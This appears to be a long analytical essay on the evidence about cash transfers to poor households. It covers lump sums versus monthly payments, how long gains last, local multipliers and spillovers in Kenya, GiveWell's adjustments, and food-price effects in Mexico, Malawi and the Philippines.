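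Poverty traps may exist for a minority of households. Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* combined data on 75,000 households from 27 trials of cash and asset transfers in 17 countries. In 60% of the trials, the average household's assets followed a pattern consistent with a trap. After allowing for differences in ability and for people who save up to invest, Jee estimated that only about a quarter of households were trapped. Some of the others would have escaped poverty without a transfer, and some earned so little from any asset that even a large transfer would not have kept them out of poverty for long.

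Jee then used his model to find the best way to divide a budget. In over 95% of cases, the best policy gave the most to the households with the fewest assets, instead of favoring those just below a threshold. Paying the households with the lowest consumption raised welfare by 18%, compared with 23% for the best policy. These gains are simulated, but they suggest that an AI allocator could achieve most of the possible welfare gain without identifying which households are trapped in poverty.

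The poorest households may be in poor or middle-income countries. *What broad lessons have we learned from 115 studies*, an Ideas for India summary of Crosta and colleagues' review, reports that the effects of cash barely vary with a country's poverty rate or income per person. If a dollar raises consumption by about the same amount in two countries, the welfare formula assigns a larger benefit to the dollar spent where people consume less.

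### Lump sums and monthly payments

If people spent money as soon as it arrived, monthly payments would score much higher under the formula than a lump sum. Someone who consumes $60 a month and spends an extra $540 in a single month gains ln(600/60), or 2.3. The same $540 spread over 24 monthly payments of $22.50 yields a gain of 24 × ln(82.5/60), or 7.6. A lump sum can do about as well only if people save it or invest it profitably.

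*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares three GiveDirectly programs in Kenya. Researchers assigned whole villages to one of the programs or to a comparison group. In the first program, every adult was to receive $22.50 a month for 12 years. In the second, adults received the same monthly amount for two years. In the third, they received about $500 at the start, equal in value to the two-year payments. When researchers interviewed people after about two years, all three groups had received about the same amount, but only the first expected more payments.

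The lump sum and the 12-year income had similar effects on local business. In the 12-year villages, businesses' revenue minus costs, not counting the owners' labor, rose by slightly more than 50%, and the number of non-farm businesses rose by a quarter. The lump-sum villages did at least as well on both measures. The villages that received two-year payments had significantly fewer businesses and lower revenues than the lump-sum villages.

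Banerjee and colleagues think big purchases explain the difference. A shopkeeper who wants $300 of stock can buy it at once with a lump sum. Someone with a long-term income can save for it, or borrow against future payments, without worrying about running short afterward. Saving up is harder with two years of small payments, and by the time a person has enough, the income is about to stop.

Monthly payments did better on some other outcomes. Mental health improved in all three groups but least in the lump-sum villages, perhaps because recipients there had put their money at risk and had no further payments to fall back on. An index of children's growth improved only with the two-year payments. But only the lump sum clearly raised the share of children who passed a set mark in the national primary school exam. In the earlier Kenyan trial, Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) also found that monthly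 payments improved food security more than lump sums did.

The results favor lump sums for starting businesses and regular payments for feeding children, and they offer little evidence that short streams of small payments raise earnings. The 12-year income looks as good as the lump sum only at the two-year mark, when most of its cost was still to come. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the team registered its main outcomes in advance. Recipients of an earlier GiveDirectly program overwhelmingly chose a lump sum over smaller payments with the same total value.

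### How long the gains last

How long a gain lasts can matter as much as its initial size. If a household receives a transfer worth three-quarters of its yearly consumption and spends it within a year, it gains ln(1.75), or 0.56. If it instead invests the money and consumes 12% more for seven years, it gains 7 × ln(1.12), or 0.79.

Kondylis and Loeser estimate that a dollar of cash adds $1.44 to consumption over the first three years after payments end, with a wide range of $0.60 to $2.30. Much of the total comes from an unusually high and imprecise figure for the second year. If that year were like the other two, the total would be about $1. An early version of Crosta and colleagues' review suggests faster fading, with effects more than 18 months after the last payment about 40% as large as earlier ones.

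In most individual trials, the gains shrink over time but don't disappear. GiveDirectly's first large Kenyan trial included a second survey more than two years after transfers ended. According to GiveDirectly, recipients still had more assets, but long-term effects on other outcomes were not yet established.

*Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) followed 1,848 underemployed people in Rwanda, aged 18 to 25 at the start, some of whom received cash from GiveDirectly. After three and a half years, about half of the one-year gains remained. Recipients had more livestock, savings and productive assets, and those who got larger transfers earned more than twice the comparison group's business profits. Their consumption was 10% to 20% higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. About a third of the businesses started with the cash were no longer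 operating. Between the two surveys, there were strict COVID-19 lockdowns and the comparison group lost about 63% of the value of its productive assets. Some of the recipients' remaining advantage may come from having had more to fall back on.

Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program gave groups of young people grants of about $375 per person to start businesses. Recipients earned more for up to four years. After nine years the earnings gains had largely disappeared, mainly because people without grants had caught up. McIntosh and Zeitlin do describe some lasting effects on assets and skilled work. Several years of higher income are still valuable, but a forecast that extended the four-year gain indefinitely would have been far too high.

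The earnings gap in Uganda reopened during the pandemic. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that after 12 years, men who had received grants earned 22% more than men who had not. GiveDirectly takes this as evidence that cash helps people withstand a crisis. That is plausible, but the result is for men only, and GiveDirectly has an interest in the most favorable reading because it delivers cash.

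The most informative long-run results are not out yet. As of June 2026, GiveDirectly said that a five- to seven-year follow-up of the Kenyan program in which infant deaths fell was complete but unpublished, and it expected ten-year results within a year. Early findings from the completed follow-up suggest that recipients spend about 12% more than similar households that got nothing. If that figure holds up in the published results, it will be the best evidence so far that a single large transfer can raise living standards for years. Until those results are published, an allocator deciding between one large payment and repeated smaller ones should count on several years of benefit and treat anything beyond that as uncertain.

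### Weaker results in the United States

Recent American trials have been more disappointing. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest. It paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and worked one to two hours less a week. Stress fell and food security improved in the first year, but these gains soon faded, and researchers found no improvement in physical health.

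Baby's First Years enrolled 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns in four parts of the United States. About 400 received $333 a month and the others $20. When the children were four, researchers found no significant differences between the groups in language, self-control or behavior.

The welfare formula predicts that American programs will do less per dollar. Adding $12,000 a year to a household that lives on $30,000 raises log utility by 0.34. Splitting the same amount among 12 people who each live on $700 a year would raise it by 10.6 in total. But this can't fully explain OpenResearch's results, because its payments were large even relative to income. They came to about 40% of the average recipient's household income every year for three years. That is more in total than the average plain cash program in Kondylis and Loeser's data, which paid 62% of a year's consumption.

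The return on investment probably explains part of the difference. A household that has never owned livestock or shop stock can earn a lot from its first few hundred dollars of capital, while most poor Americans work for wages and have no comparable purchase to make. Data on Norwegian lottery winners fit this explanation. In Kondylis and Loeser's comparison, they spent 52 cents of each dollar in the first year and 10 cents in the third, while the corresponding increases in consumption in developing countries were 36 and 32 cents.

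The trials also measured different benefits. Infant deaths were common in the Kenyan villages, so cash could prevent many of them. American recipients already had far better access to hospitals and food aid, so cash could improve their health less. Large pandemic payments from the US government may have further reduced the differences between the treatment and comparison groups, because families in both received them. That would help explain the weak results in 2021 more than the lack of effects several years later. The fall in working hours is harder to classify as a benefit or a loss. People may value the extra time with their families, which the formula doesn't count, but the fall also means that some of the money replaced earnings.

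Benefits to children might take decades to appear, and the children in Baby's First Years won't reach working age until the late 2030s. GiveDirectly cites older studies in which American children whose families received cash in the 1930s lived about a year longer, and those whose families got larger child tax credits earned 1% to 2% more as adults. These studies were not randomized trials, and the families in the 1930s were much poorer than those in Baby's First Years.

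## How spending reaches people who received nothing

A household that spends its transfer on a new roof pays a hardware shop and a builder, who may have received nothing from the program. The most detailed evidence on what such people gain comes from the Kenyan program in which infant deaths fell. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) used that program to study the whole local economy. GiveDirectly ran the program, and Paul Niehaus, one of the paper's five authors, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board when the paper appeared.

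### The Kenya village experiment

The study area, 653 villages in Siaya County, is home to about 280,000 people. Over 10,500 households with thatched roofs received the $1,000 payments. Siaya is poor but densely populated, and a typical household has seven other villages within 2 kilometers, so money paid in one village could easily reach others nearby.

The researchers randomly chose which groups of villages would have more villages paid, and then which villages in each group would be paid. The program reached two-thirds of the villages in 33 groups and one-third in the other 35, so some villages that received nothing had a lot of new money nearby and others had little. The researchers then estimated how each household's spending changed with the amount paid around it, usually within 2 kilometers.

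About a third of households in the paid villages qualified. The transfers equaled about 16% of those villages' annual GDP during the 12 months with the most transfers, and 24% over the full two years. Interviewers surveyed the typical household 19 months after the program's start date in its village, or about 11 months after the last payment. The table shows yearly changes in purchasing-power dollars, with standard errors in parentheses. The non-recipients are thatched-roof households in the unpaid villages and households with better roofs in all the villages.

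| Yearly change per household | Recipients | Non-recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $339 (109) | $335 (123) |
| Income, not counting the transfer | $136 (92) | $225 (86) |
| Wages | $74 (61) | $183 (66) |
| Net gifts from other households | −$7 (13) | $9 (19) |

Recipients and people who received nothing were both spending about 13% more than they would have without the program, but they didn't necessarily benefit equally. Recipients had already spent much of their money before the interviewers came, and their houses were worth 79% more.

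Non-recipients appear to have paid for their extra spending by earning more, mostly in wages. Egger and colleagues found no sign that they borrowed, sold assets or accepted gifts to fund it. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received transfers and 48% in those that did not, and businesses in both spent more on labor. Non-recipients did not clearly work more hours in total, so higher hourly pay probably explains most of the gain in wages. Prices hardly rose, so non-recipients could buy more goods with the extra income.

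Recipients' own businesses grew no faster than other people's, and businesses in general invested little. New customers therefore seem to have mattered more than new capital.

### Rounds of spending

The local multiplier is the rise in an area's total income per dollar transferred into it. Suppose that a share *k* of each dollar people receive becomes new income for somebody else in the area. They save the rest or spend it on goods from elsewhere. The first round of spending creates *k* dollars of local income. The people who earn it spend it in the same way, which creates *k*² dollars, and so on:

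*k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = *k* / (1 − *k*)

The total leaves out the transfer itself, because nobody in the area produced anything to earn it. Each dollar transferred creates another dollar of local income if *k* is 0.5, and $2.50 if *k* is about 0.71. Small differences in *k* have large effects because they compound with each round of spending.

Egger and colleagues estimated that recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, and that about four-fifths of that spending went to local work and goods. That makes *k* about 0.76 and the multiplier 3.2, if everyone who later earns the money spends it as recipients did.

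They also measured the multiplier directly over 29 months, in two ways. Adding up extra household spending and business investment gave 2.58, and using extra wages, profits and other local income gave 2.47. The average is 2.52, with a standard error of 1.39, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 5.2. A one-sided test of the average rejects a negative multiplier (*p* = 0.03) but not one below 1 (*p* = 0.14). A joint test of the two measures gave somewhat stronger evidence against a multiplier below 1 (*p* = 0.07).

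The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they use different survey questions. But both cover the same villages over the same months, so if the areas that received cash happened to be doing better for some other reason, both estimates would be too high.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the first months after payment, when people probably spent the most and the researchers interviewed few of them. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the spending estimate to 2.07 and the income estimate to 1.44. Filling the gap with data from GiveDirectly's earlier Kenyan trial raises the spending estimate to 3.14. The researchers also couldn't observe how much the area imported. When they assumed that a fifth of the extra spending went to imported goods, the spending estimate fell from 2.58 to about 2.05.

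The multiplier can be large even though each neighbor gains modestly, because there are many neighbors. GiveWell reports about four nearby non-recipient households for every recipient. If each spends $335 more a year, together they spend $1,340 more. The transfer was worth $1,871 in the same purchasing-power dollars, so neighbors' spending rose by about 72 cents a year for each dollar transferred.

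The money came from donors outside the area, so local people paid no taxes to fund it, and it was too small relative to Kenya's economy to affect the exchange rate. Neither would necessarily hold for a national program.

### Slack

Surprisingly, businesses sold much more without hiring many more people or buying many more machines. The most likely explanation is slack, meaning that workers and equipment had been partly idle.

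A village miller might have enough customers for two hours of grinding a day but keep the mill open all day because they come at unpredictable times. If the number of customers doubles, the miller can grind for four hours without a second machine or an extra worker. A shopkeeper who spends most of the day waiting can also serve more people at little extra cost, apart from buying more stock. The average non-farm business in the Kenyan experiment had only 1.9 customers an hour.

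*Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measured slack directly. The team, which includes three of the experiment's five authors, surveyed 5,380 businesses in Siaya and in four large markets in Nairobi, Kenya's capital. Interviewers discreetly watched workers at some of them. Workers in rural villages spent less than half of their time on productive tasks, while those in the Nairobi markets spent 85%. Among rural businesses, 37% said they could produce 10% more at no extra cost, compared with 3% in Nairobi. The surveys took place between 2021 and 2024, years after the payments, so they can't show how much slack there was when the money arrived. But they suggest that slack is normal in Siaya rather than limited to bad years.

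Walker and colleagues attribute slack, or unused capacity, to businesses being unable to buy half a mill or hire a third of a shopkeeper. This matters most for very small businesses, and about 90% of those in rural Siaya have no employees besides the owner. In the team's economic model, a business below capacity meets new demand by selling more at the same price. Once it reaches capacity, it raises prices until it is worth hiring another worker. A small increase in demand therefore mostly raises output, while a very large one increasingly raises prices.

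The researchers fitted the model to data on Siaya's households and businesses, without using the measured effects of the transfers, and then simulated the program. The model predicted that farm employment would fall by 8.8%, close to the 8.1% fall in the experiment. It also produced an inflation-adjusted multiplier of 1.5, well below the experiment's estimate of 2.5 but within its wide interval.

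The two multipliers measure slightly different things. Walker and colleagues count the transfer itself as income, so their multiplier of 1.5 means about 50 cents of additional income per dollar transferred. Egger and colleagues' income estimate of 2.47 leaves the transfer out. Slack of this kind therefore explains only about a fifth of that estimate, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be as low as the model's.

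The model can also simulate places that are more like cities.

| Simulated program | Multiplier, including the transfer |
|---|---|
| Siaya as it was | 1.54 |
| All money goes to villages near markets with above-median slack | 1.56 |
| All money goes to the two largest towns | 1.42 |
| Travel to the five largest markets costs a tenth as much | 1.25 |
| Businesses can hire any fraction of a worker | 1.14 |

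In a simulation of Siaya with cheaper travel, people can easily reach the big markets, so sellers there are busier and have less spare capacity. The additional income falls from about 54 cents per dollar to 25. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a city like Nairobi, where other differences could matter too.

### Unpaid villages that gained

The model can also be used to check the experiment's method. Egger and colleagues compared households where a lot of money was paid out nearby with households where little was. About a fifth of household spending takes place more than 4 kilometers from home, so even villages with little money nearby could have gained from the program. If they did, the comparison understates the total effect.

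Walker and colleagues used a simulation, where the true effect is known, to test how much of it each method captures. They estimate that simply comparing paid and unpaid villages would miss about 40% of the average income gain. Accounting for money paid within 2 kilometers reduces the missing share to 23%, and extending the distance to 4 kilometers reduces it to 17%. They conclude that the experiment's estimate of the multiplier is about 20% too low.

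Correcting for this would raise the estimate from 2.5 to about 3, even further from the model's prediction. The correction depends on the model being right about where people shop and how businesses respond, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. The model's results do suggest that the program did not enrich some villages by impoverishing others. Of more than 850 simulated villages and towns, only six lost income, each by less than 1%.

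### Slack or trade?

Goods from outside can also meet new demand without raising prices much. If recipients want more soap and traders can bring it from the city, local producers don't need spare capacity. *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* (Kim and VanVuren, 2026) presents a model that includes both spare capacity and openness to outside trade.

Researchers distinguish slack, meaning idle local capacity, from trade with other areas by comparing two multipliers. The consumption multiplier is the rise in local consumption per dollar transferred, and the income multiplier is the rise in local income. Suppose a recipient spends $100 on furniture from a local carpenter who had been waiting for work. Local consumption and income both rise. If the recipient instead buys $100 of furniture made in the city, local consumption rises by the same amount, but most of the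 income goes to the city. The smaller the gap between the two multipliers, the more the evidence favors slack over trade.

If slack keeps prices down, money does the most good in isolated places with few customers, and the danger is giving one village so much that its businesses can't meet the demand. If trade keeps prices down, well-connected places are the better choice, and the danger is paying too many places at once, because their residents will all compete for the same outside goods.

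Kim and VanVuren fitted their model to data from Chiradzulu in southern Malawi, where GiveDirectly is running another large experiment. Observers recorded what workers at businesses there were doing every three minutes, and found them waiting for customers or otherwise idle 71% of the time. In the model, businesses could meet all the new demand even with half as much spare capacity.

The area is also very open to outside trade, so only about 57% of household spending becomes income in the household's own traditional authority, an administrative area that contains many villages. Because the area has so much slack, it doesn't need outside goods to hold prices down, and buying them mainly sends money elsewhere. If households spend 93 cents of each dollar, as in Kenya, and 57% of that becomes local income, *k* is about 0.53, and the simple formula gives a multiplier of about 1.1.

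Not counting the transfer, the full model predicts a multiplier between 1.1, if people can switch freely from farming to selling, and 1.5, if nobody switches. After the payments, some farmers open stalls to attract the new customers. But the customers have only so much to spend, so each new stall mostly takes sales from the others. Switching lowers the multiplier because total sales barely change while the harvest shrinks.

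Kim and VanVuren prefer 1.5. Their model of Kenya gives 1.6 with free switching and 2.5 with none. The experiment's estimate matches 2.5 but is too imprecise to rule out 1.6. Kim and VanVuren put the lower end of its 95% interval at 1.34, while the standard error that Egger and colleagues report implies a lower end slightly below zero. The main model treats transport costs as a pure loss, but some of that money pays local drivers and traders. If all transport costs became local income, the Malawian range would be 1.5 to 2.1.

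The main model's multipliers for consumption (1.08) and income (1.13) are close, so Malawi's economy behaves like a slack one despite its heavy outside trade.

### Spreading the money

Kim and VanVuren also used the model to compare ways of dividing a fixed budget. Welfare was highest when every area received money and each household got a smaller payment. This produced about 25% more welfare per dollar than the worst division, mainly because the welfare formula values extra money less the more a household has. The result somewhat overstates the case for spreading the money, because the calculation ignores the cost of finding and enrolling more households.

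Local output was highest under the opposite plan, which sent all the money to one area in very large payments. Doubling a payment less than doubles the hours taken out of farming, so less of the harvest is lost per dollar. The advantage is small, since the multiplier varies only from about 1.13 to 1.20 across all the plans.

### The Chiradzulu trial

The trial in Chiradzulu will test these predictions with a much larger shock than Kenya's. GiveDirectly pays about $550 to every adult in the chosen places, or $1,100 to a couple. As in Kenya, two-thirds of places receive the program in high-saturation groups and one-third in low-saturation groups. Kim and VanVuren describe the lottery as being among villages in one passage and among traditional authorities in another. Traditional authorities are larger areas, so a lottery among them would make the results less precise.

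Everyone in a place that receives transfers qualifies for them, so the trial can only measure spillovers to other places, not to unpaid neighbors in the same place.

As of June 2026, the trial was still under way and no post-payment data were available. Kim and VanVuren published their predictions in advance, so the predictions can be tested against the results. Their forecast covers the first 27 months after the transfer. They suggest that future trials also interview households in the first few months, when most of the switching between farming and selling should happen.

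The same transfer can be described as a larger or smaller shock depending on whether it is compared with consumption or income. Kim and VanVuren put the payments at 70% of yearly household consumption and at 70% to 100% of yearly household income. Surveys in poor villages often record less income than consumption, as they did in Siaya. Suppose a couple receives $1,100, consumes $1,570 worth of goods a year and reports a yearly income of $1,300. The transfer is 70% of their consumption and 85% of their income. Researchers can estimate local GDP from either consumption or income, so they could describe the same program as a shock of 70% or 85% of GDP.

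The size of the shock also depends on the area over which it is measured. If two-thirds of the places in an area receive transfers worth 70% of their GDP, and all places are equally rich, the shock to the whole area is about 47% of its GDP. The 70% for Malawi's recipient places is about three times the closest Kenyan figure, the 24% of GDP that recipient villages received over two years.

### Which neighbors gained

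In Siaya, nearly all of the gains to non-recipients went to households that were too well off to qualify. In the World Bank's *Who benefits from the indirect effects of cash transfer programs?*, the economist Berk Özler cites a table in the online appendix to Egger and colleagues' study. Households with better roofs spent $412 more a year (standard error $148). Thatched-roof households in unpaid villages spent only $21 more (standard error $84), so they may have gained a little, lost a little or seen no change. Özler argues that if all non-recipients had fared like the poor ones, the multiplier would have been close to 1.

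Better-off households are more likely to own a shop or workshop that can serve the new customers. Egger and colleagues also note the difference and suggest that these households may be better placed to take the new wage work too. According to Özler, GiveWell found in the raw data that better-off households gained about as much in unpaid villages as in paid ones, so distance from the money doesn't seem to explain the difference.

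The difference helps reconcile the experiment with GiveDirectly's earlier Kenyan trial, which found harm to non-recipients. In that trial, poor households that received nothing in paid villages consumed 4% less than households in unpaid villages after nine months, and 16% less after three years. Haushofer and Shapiro did not survey better-off neighbors, so their results could not show whether those neighbors gained. The poor households left out may have lost a little while their better-off neighbors gained a lot.

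Özler's point doesn't reduce the total gain, but it makes that gain less valuable if a dollar matters more to the poor. Inequality in spending and wealth did not clearly fall in the paid villages, and wealth inequality rose slightly in the unpaid ones. Still, few people in Siaya are well off by any wider standard. The average household in unpaid, low-saturation villages spent about $2,500 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, and a typical household has four or five members.

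An allocator shouldn't expect spillovers to make up for leaving out poor households. If it can afford to pay only half the poor in a village, the experiment gives little reason to think the other half will gain much.

### How much to discount the result

GiveWell accepts that non-recipients probably gain, but it sharply reduced the Kenyan estimate. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that non-recipients' gains are about 180% as large as recipients' gains in consumption. GiveWell's 2024 analysis uses 59% to 68%, depending on the country.

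It reached these figures by multiplying 2.5 by four factors:

- 0.7, to remove the gains of recipients themselves.
- 0.6, for doubts about the estimate.
- 0.7 to 0.8, because current programs pay everyone in a village and often work in poorer, more remote places.
- 0.8, because better-off people probably receive more of the gains.

GiveWell doubted the estimate for several reasons. The standard errors are large, and the researchers could not observe imports. GiveWell was also surprised that neighbors could gain so much while prices barely moved. Of six papers that measured spillovers from GiveDirectly's lump sums, four found no effect or a slightly negative one, and the two that found positive effects both come from the Siaya experiment.

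The four other papers are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. Haushofer and Shapiro assumed that the transfers did not affect villages about a kilometer away that received none. If those villages gained, non-recipients in the villages that received transfers would look worse off than they were. McIntosh and Zeitlin's study in Rwanda and Banerjee and colleagues' study in Kenya were not designed to vary the amount of money across wider areas, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. GiveWell paid for an outside reanalysis of the Siaya data by Michael Wiebe, who found no major problems.

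One of GiveWell's reasons for caution appears to be mistaken. GiveWell argues that the program probably harmed the distant comparison villages by raising prices, which would make the multiplier too high, and it cites the slack study as support. In the October 2024 version of that study, Walker and colleagues conclude the opposite. They find that the experiment missed a larger share of the price rise than of the income gain, which may explain GiveWell's reading. But in their simulation the income gains outweigh the higher prices, so the experiment's multiplier is too low.

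The discount for paying everyone is also open to dispute. GiveWell expects smaller spillovers when whole villages receive money, and thinks people in very agricultural areas may struggle to move into other work. But in Walker and colleagues' model, the multiplier falls only slightly even when transfers reach 60% of a paid village's GDP, and remote places start with more slack. The Chiradzulu results should help settle this, because the trial pays everyone in a poor, mostly rural area.

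GiveWell calls its adjustments speculative and says reasonable people could choose others. Even after these downward adjustments, gains to non-recipients make up about a third of the program's estimated benefits in Rwanda, the middle case among the five countries GiveWell analyzed. Taking the Kenyan result at face value would raise the program's cost-effectiveness from 3–4 times GiveWell's benchmark to about 4–6 times. GiveWell still estimated 3–4 times in *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025), below the 6 times it currently looks for in programs that raise incomes.

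Nobody yet knows how long the gains to neighbors last. In preliminary results from five to seven years after the Siaya payments, non-recipients were still consuming 8% more than distant households that had also received nothing, but the difference could be due to chance.

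## When transfers raise prices and who is harmed

Prices hardly moved in Siaya because shops and workers there could supply most of what recipients wanted. Where sellers can't do that, the same spending raises prices, and households that got no transfer have to pay more for food.

### How far prices rise

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity people buy falls when the price rises by 1%. Call the first *S* and the second *D*. Suppose transfers make people in a village want *d* percent more eggs at the old price, and the price then rises by *p* percent. The higher price puts some buyers off, so they end up wanting *d* − *D* × *p* percent more than before. Sellers offer *S* × *p* percent more. The price settles where the two are equal:

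*p* ≈ *d* / (*S* + *D*)

If demand shifts by 15% and *D* is 0.8, a supply elasticity of 10 gives a price rise of 1.4%, and people end up with nearly 14% more eggs. With a supply elasticity of 1, the price rises by 8.3% and they end up with only about 8% more.

Demand for some foods can rise by a larger percentage than village income. *Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025), a review of 12 studies for IFPRI, cites Kenyan research in which demand for meat, fish and dairy products rose faster with income than demand for other foods. Animal products are also hard to supply at short notice. Eggs break on bad roads and fresh meat spoils, whereas traders can restock rice more easily. People whose incomes rise therefore often want more of the foods whose prices rise most easily.

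When the price of a good rises, a household's loss is roughly the price increase multiplied by the share of its budget spent on that good. A family that spends 5% of its budget on eggs loses about 0.4% of its purchasing power when egg prices rise 8.3%. A neighbor who sells eggs gains from the same increase. The people most at risk buy most of their food, sell none, and receive neither a transfer nor the extra wages that a transfer program can bring.

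### Small average effects in Kenya

GiveDirectly says the price data from Siaya consist of 320,000 quotes for over 70 goods in 61 markets. Egger and colleagues found that the program raised prices by 0.1% on average. According to Allen and Gentilini, the 95% confidence interval rules out an average rise above 0.22%, or a rise of 1.2% or more for any single product.

These figures come from comparing markets near more of the money with markets near less, so they exclude any price rise common to both. When Walker and colleagues used their model of slack to include this shared rise, they estimated average inflation of 1.3%. That is 13 times the original figure but still small compared with the 13% rise in non-recipients' spending.

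Price effects also varied somewhat between places. Egger and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in food prices in the quarter of markets with the worst access to other markets.

### Cash and food boxes in Mexico

In an experiment comparing cash with food, the Mexican government randomly divided about 200 poor rural villages into three groups for its Programa de Apoyo Alimentario. Poor households in one group received a monthly box of packaged food worth about 200 pesos ($20), which the government trucked in. Those in another group received a similar value in cash, and those in the third received nothing. On average, 89% of households qualified.

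*The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) found no detectable price rise in villages that received cash. In villages that received food, prices of the delivered foods fell by 3.7%. Both kinds of transfer raise demand by making people better off, but the food deliveries also increased supply. The price gap between the two groups lasted throughout the period the data cover, from 8 to 22 months into the program.

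Nearly all of the effect came from the less developed half of the villages, which were poorer, smaller or more remote. There, cash raised local income by about 10% and food prices by 1.5%, while the boxed foods cost 5% less in villages that received food than in villages that received cash. Cunha and colleagues calculate that giving food instead of cash in those villages lowered prices enough to provide consumers with an extra benefit worth about 14% of the transfer. The estimates have wide confidence intervals, and the lower prices hurt local food producers.

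Part of the reason seems to be a lack of competition. In a village with one or two shops, shopkeepers who see that customers have more money can charge them more, even if the shops' own costs haven't risen. Free food makes it harder for shopkeepers to raise prices, because customers no longer have to buy as much. A similar problem may exist in northern Canada, where a study that Allen and Gentilini cite links larger child benefits to higher food prices in remote communities with few stores.

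Although nearly nine in ten Mexican households qualified, the payments were small, so saturation by itself is a poor guide to the risk.

### A year's income in Khongoni

The largest payments relative to the local economy went to Khongoni, a rural area in Malawi near the capital, Lilongwe. GiveDirectly gave about $550 to every adult there, over 85,000 people, before it began the Chiradzulu program. The total roughly equaled a year of local GDP.

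GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) reports that prices rose by about 1% compared with surrounding areas, and that the difference had disappeared after five months. That is a small effect for so much money. GiveDirectly gives several reasons. Traders ordered more stock, and new traders came in. Some sellers said they kept prices steady to avoid a bad reputation once the cash was gone. Recipients could also go to several markets, including those in Lilongwe. GiveDirectly adds that households spread their spending over months, although its surveys found that spending had quadrupled three months after payment.

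Because every adult was going to get the money, GiveDirectly could randomize only the timing. It divided Khongoni into 34 groups of villages, each roughly the area served by one market, and paid them in random order over about a year. Comparing groups paid early with groups still waiting gives good evidence of the effects in the first months. After every group had been paid, the only places left for a longer-run comparison were outside Khongoni, and they were not part of the randomization. Traders may also serve markets on both sides of Khongoni's boundary, so prices could have risen a little outside it too.

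The evidence on poverty is weaker. GiveDirectly reports that the share of adults living on more than $3 a day rose from 36% to about 79% within a year. These figures come from its own surveys before and after payment, with no comparison group, so a better harvest would look like an effect of the cash. Leaving out the estimated value of lasting purchases such as roofs and solar panels lowers the later figure from 79% to 65%. An earlier analysis put the starting figure at 18%, and GiveDirectly thinks the true figure is between 18% and 36%. With gains this large, some of the improvement is very likely real, but the surveys can't show how much.

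Khongoni's location probably helped keep inflation low. A village several hours from the nearest large market could not restock from Lilongwe, so an allocator should be careful about expecting only 1% inflation in such a village.

### The Philippine program

The most worrying evidence comes from the Philippines. In 2009 the government began a conditional cash program, Pantawid, for poor families with young children. Payments were about 23% of household income and continued for years. Officials used a proxy means test, which predicts income from things that are easier to observe, and accepted families whose predicted income was at most about $2.15 per person per day.

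The pilot included 130 poor villages, and a lottery assigned half of them to the program. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, used surveys from 2011, about two and a half years after the start. To measure harm to non-recipients, they compared families just above the income cutoff in program villages with families just above it in the other villages. Officials had predicted incomes in both groups, so the researchers could also calculate how many households would have qualified in villages without the program. Median saturation, the share of a village's households that met the income cutoff, was 65%.

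On average, food prices hardly changed. Allen and Gentilini report effects of 0.0% for rice and sugar and 1.7% for eggs (interval −1.0% to 4.4%). But in villages with above-median saturation, egg prices rose by a statistically significant 6.0%. In the talk *The Unintended Consequences of Cash Transfers*, Kandpal (2019), one of the study's four authors, put the increase in the most saturated areas at about 25%. Rice and sugar prices did not rise even there.

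The researchers also examined national household budget surveys from 2009, 2012 and 2015, as the program expanded. Across 93 foods, prices of perishable foods rose more where more households qualified, but prices of other foods did not. Nobody randomized the national expansion, so something else about those places could explain the pattern, but the pattern matches the experiment's results.

Among children in families just above the cutoff, stunting was 11 percentage points higher in program villages. This was a 34% increase, which implies that about a third would have been stunted without the program. Those in program villages were also 0.4 SD shorter for their age on average.

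### Which villages the stunting figure covers

Accounts of the study differ on where stunting rose by 11 percentage points. Allen and Gentilini place the rise in villages with above-median saturation. Kandpal, in a Center for Global Development post, places the 34% increase in the areas with the highest saturation.

The researchers' summaries indicate that 11 points is the average increase across all the study villages, and that the increase was larger in the saturated ones. The published abstract gives 11 points as the general effect on non-recipient children and says the effects grow with the size of the village income shock and with remoteness. An earlier version, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2018), reported the same 11 points and even greater increases in the most saturated areas. Kandpal also presented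 the 34% as an overall figure and noted that the effect was largest where the most households received money.

The "all villages" estimate comes from an unusual set of places, because the pilot deliberately used poor villages. Among families outside the program, it applies only to those just above the cutoff.

Children in recipient families gained 0.26 SD in height for age, and severe stunting among them fell by 40%. If 65% of a village's children gained 0.26 SD and the other 35% lost 0.4 SD, the average gain would be only 0.03 SD. Better-off families probably lost less than those near the cutoff, so the true average may be higher. But a program can clearly improve the health of children in the families it pays while doing little for the village's children on average.

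### Can egg prices explain so much stunting?

If the 11 points are an average for all the study villages, the right comparison is the average price change across those same villages. For eggs, that change is 1.7% and not statistically significant.

Suppose a child would normally eat 15 eggs a month and the family's demand elasticity is 0.8. A 1.7% price rise would reduce that by about a fifth of an egg a month, a 6% rise by less than one egg, and a 25% rise by three. The first two reductions seem too small to stunt one more child in nine. Three fewer eggs a month, along with less fish and meat, is a more plausible cause, but prices rose by 25% only in the most saturated villages. If all the extra stunting had occurred in villages with half of the children, the stunting rate there would have had to rise by 22 percentage points, from about 32% to 54%.

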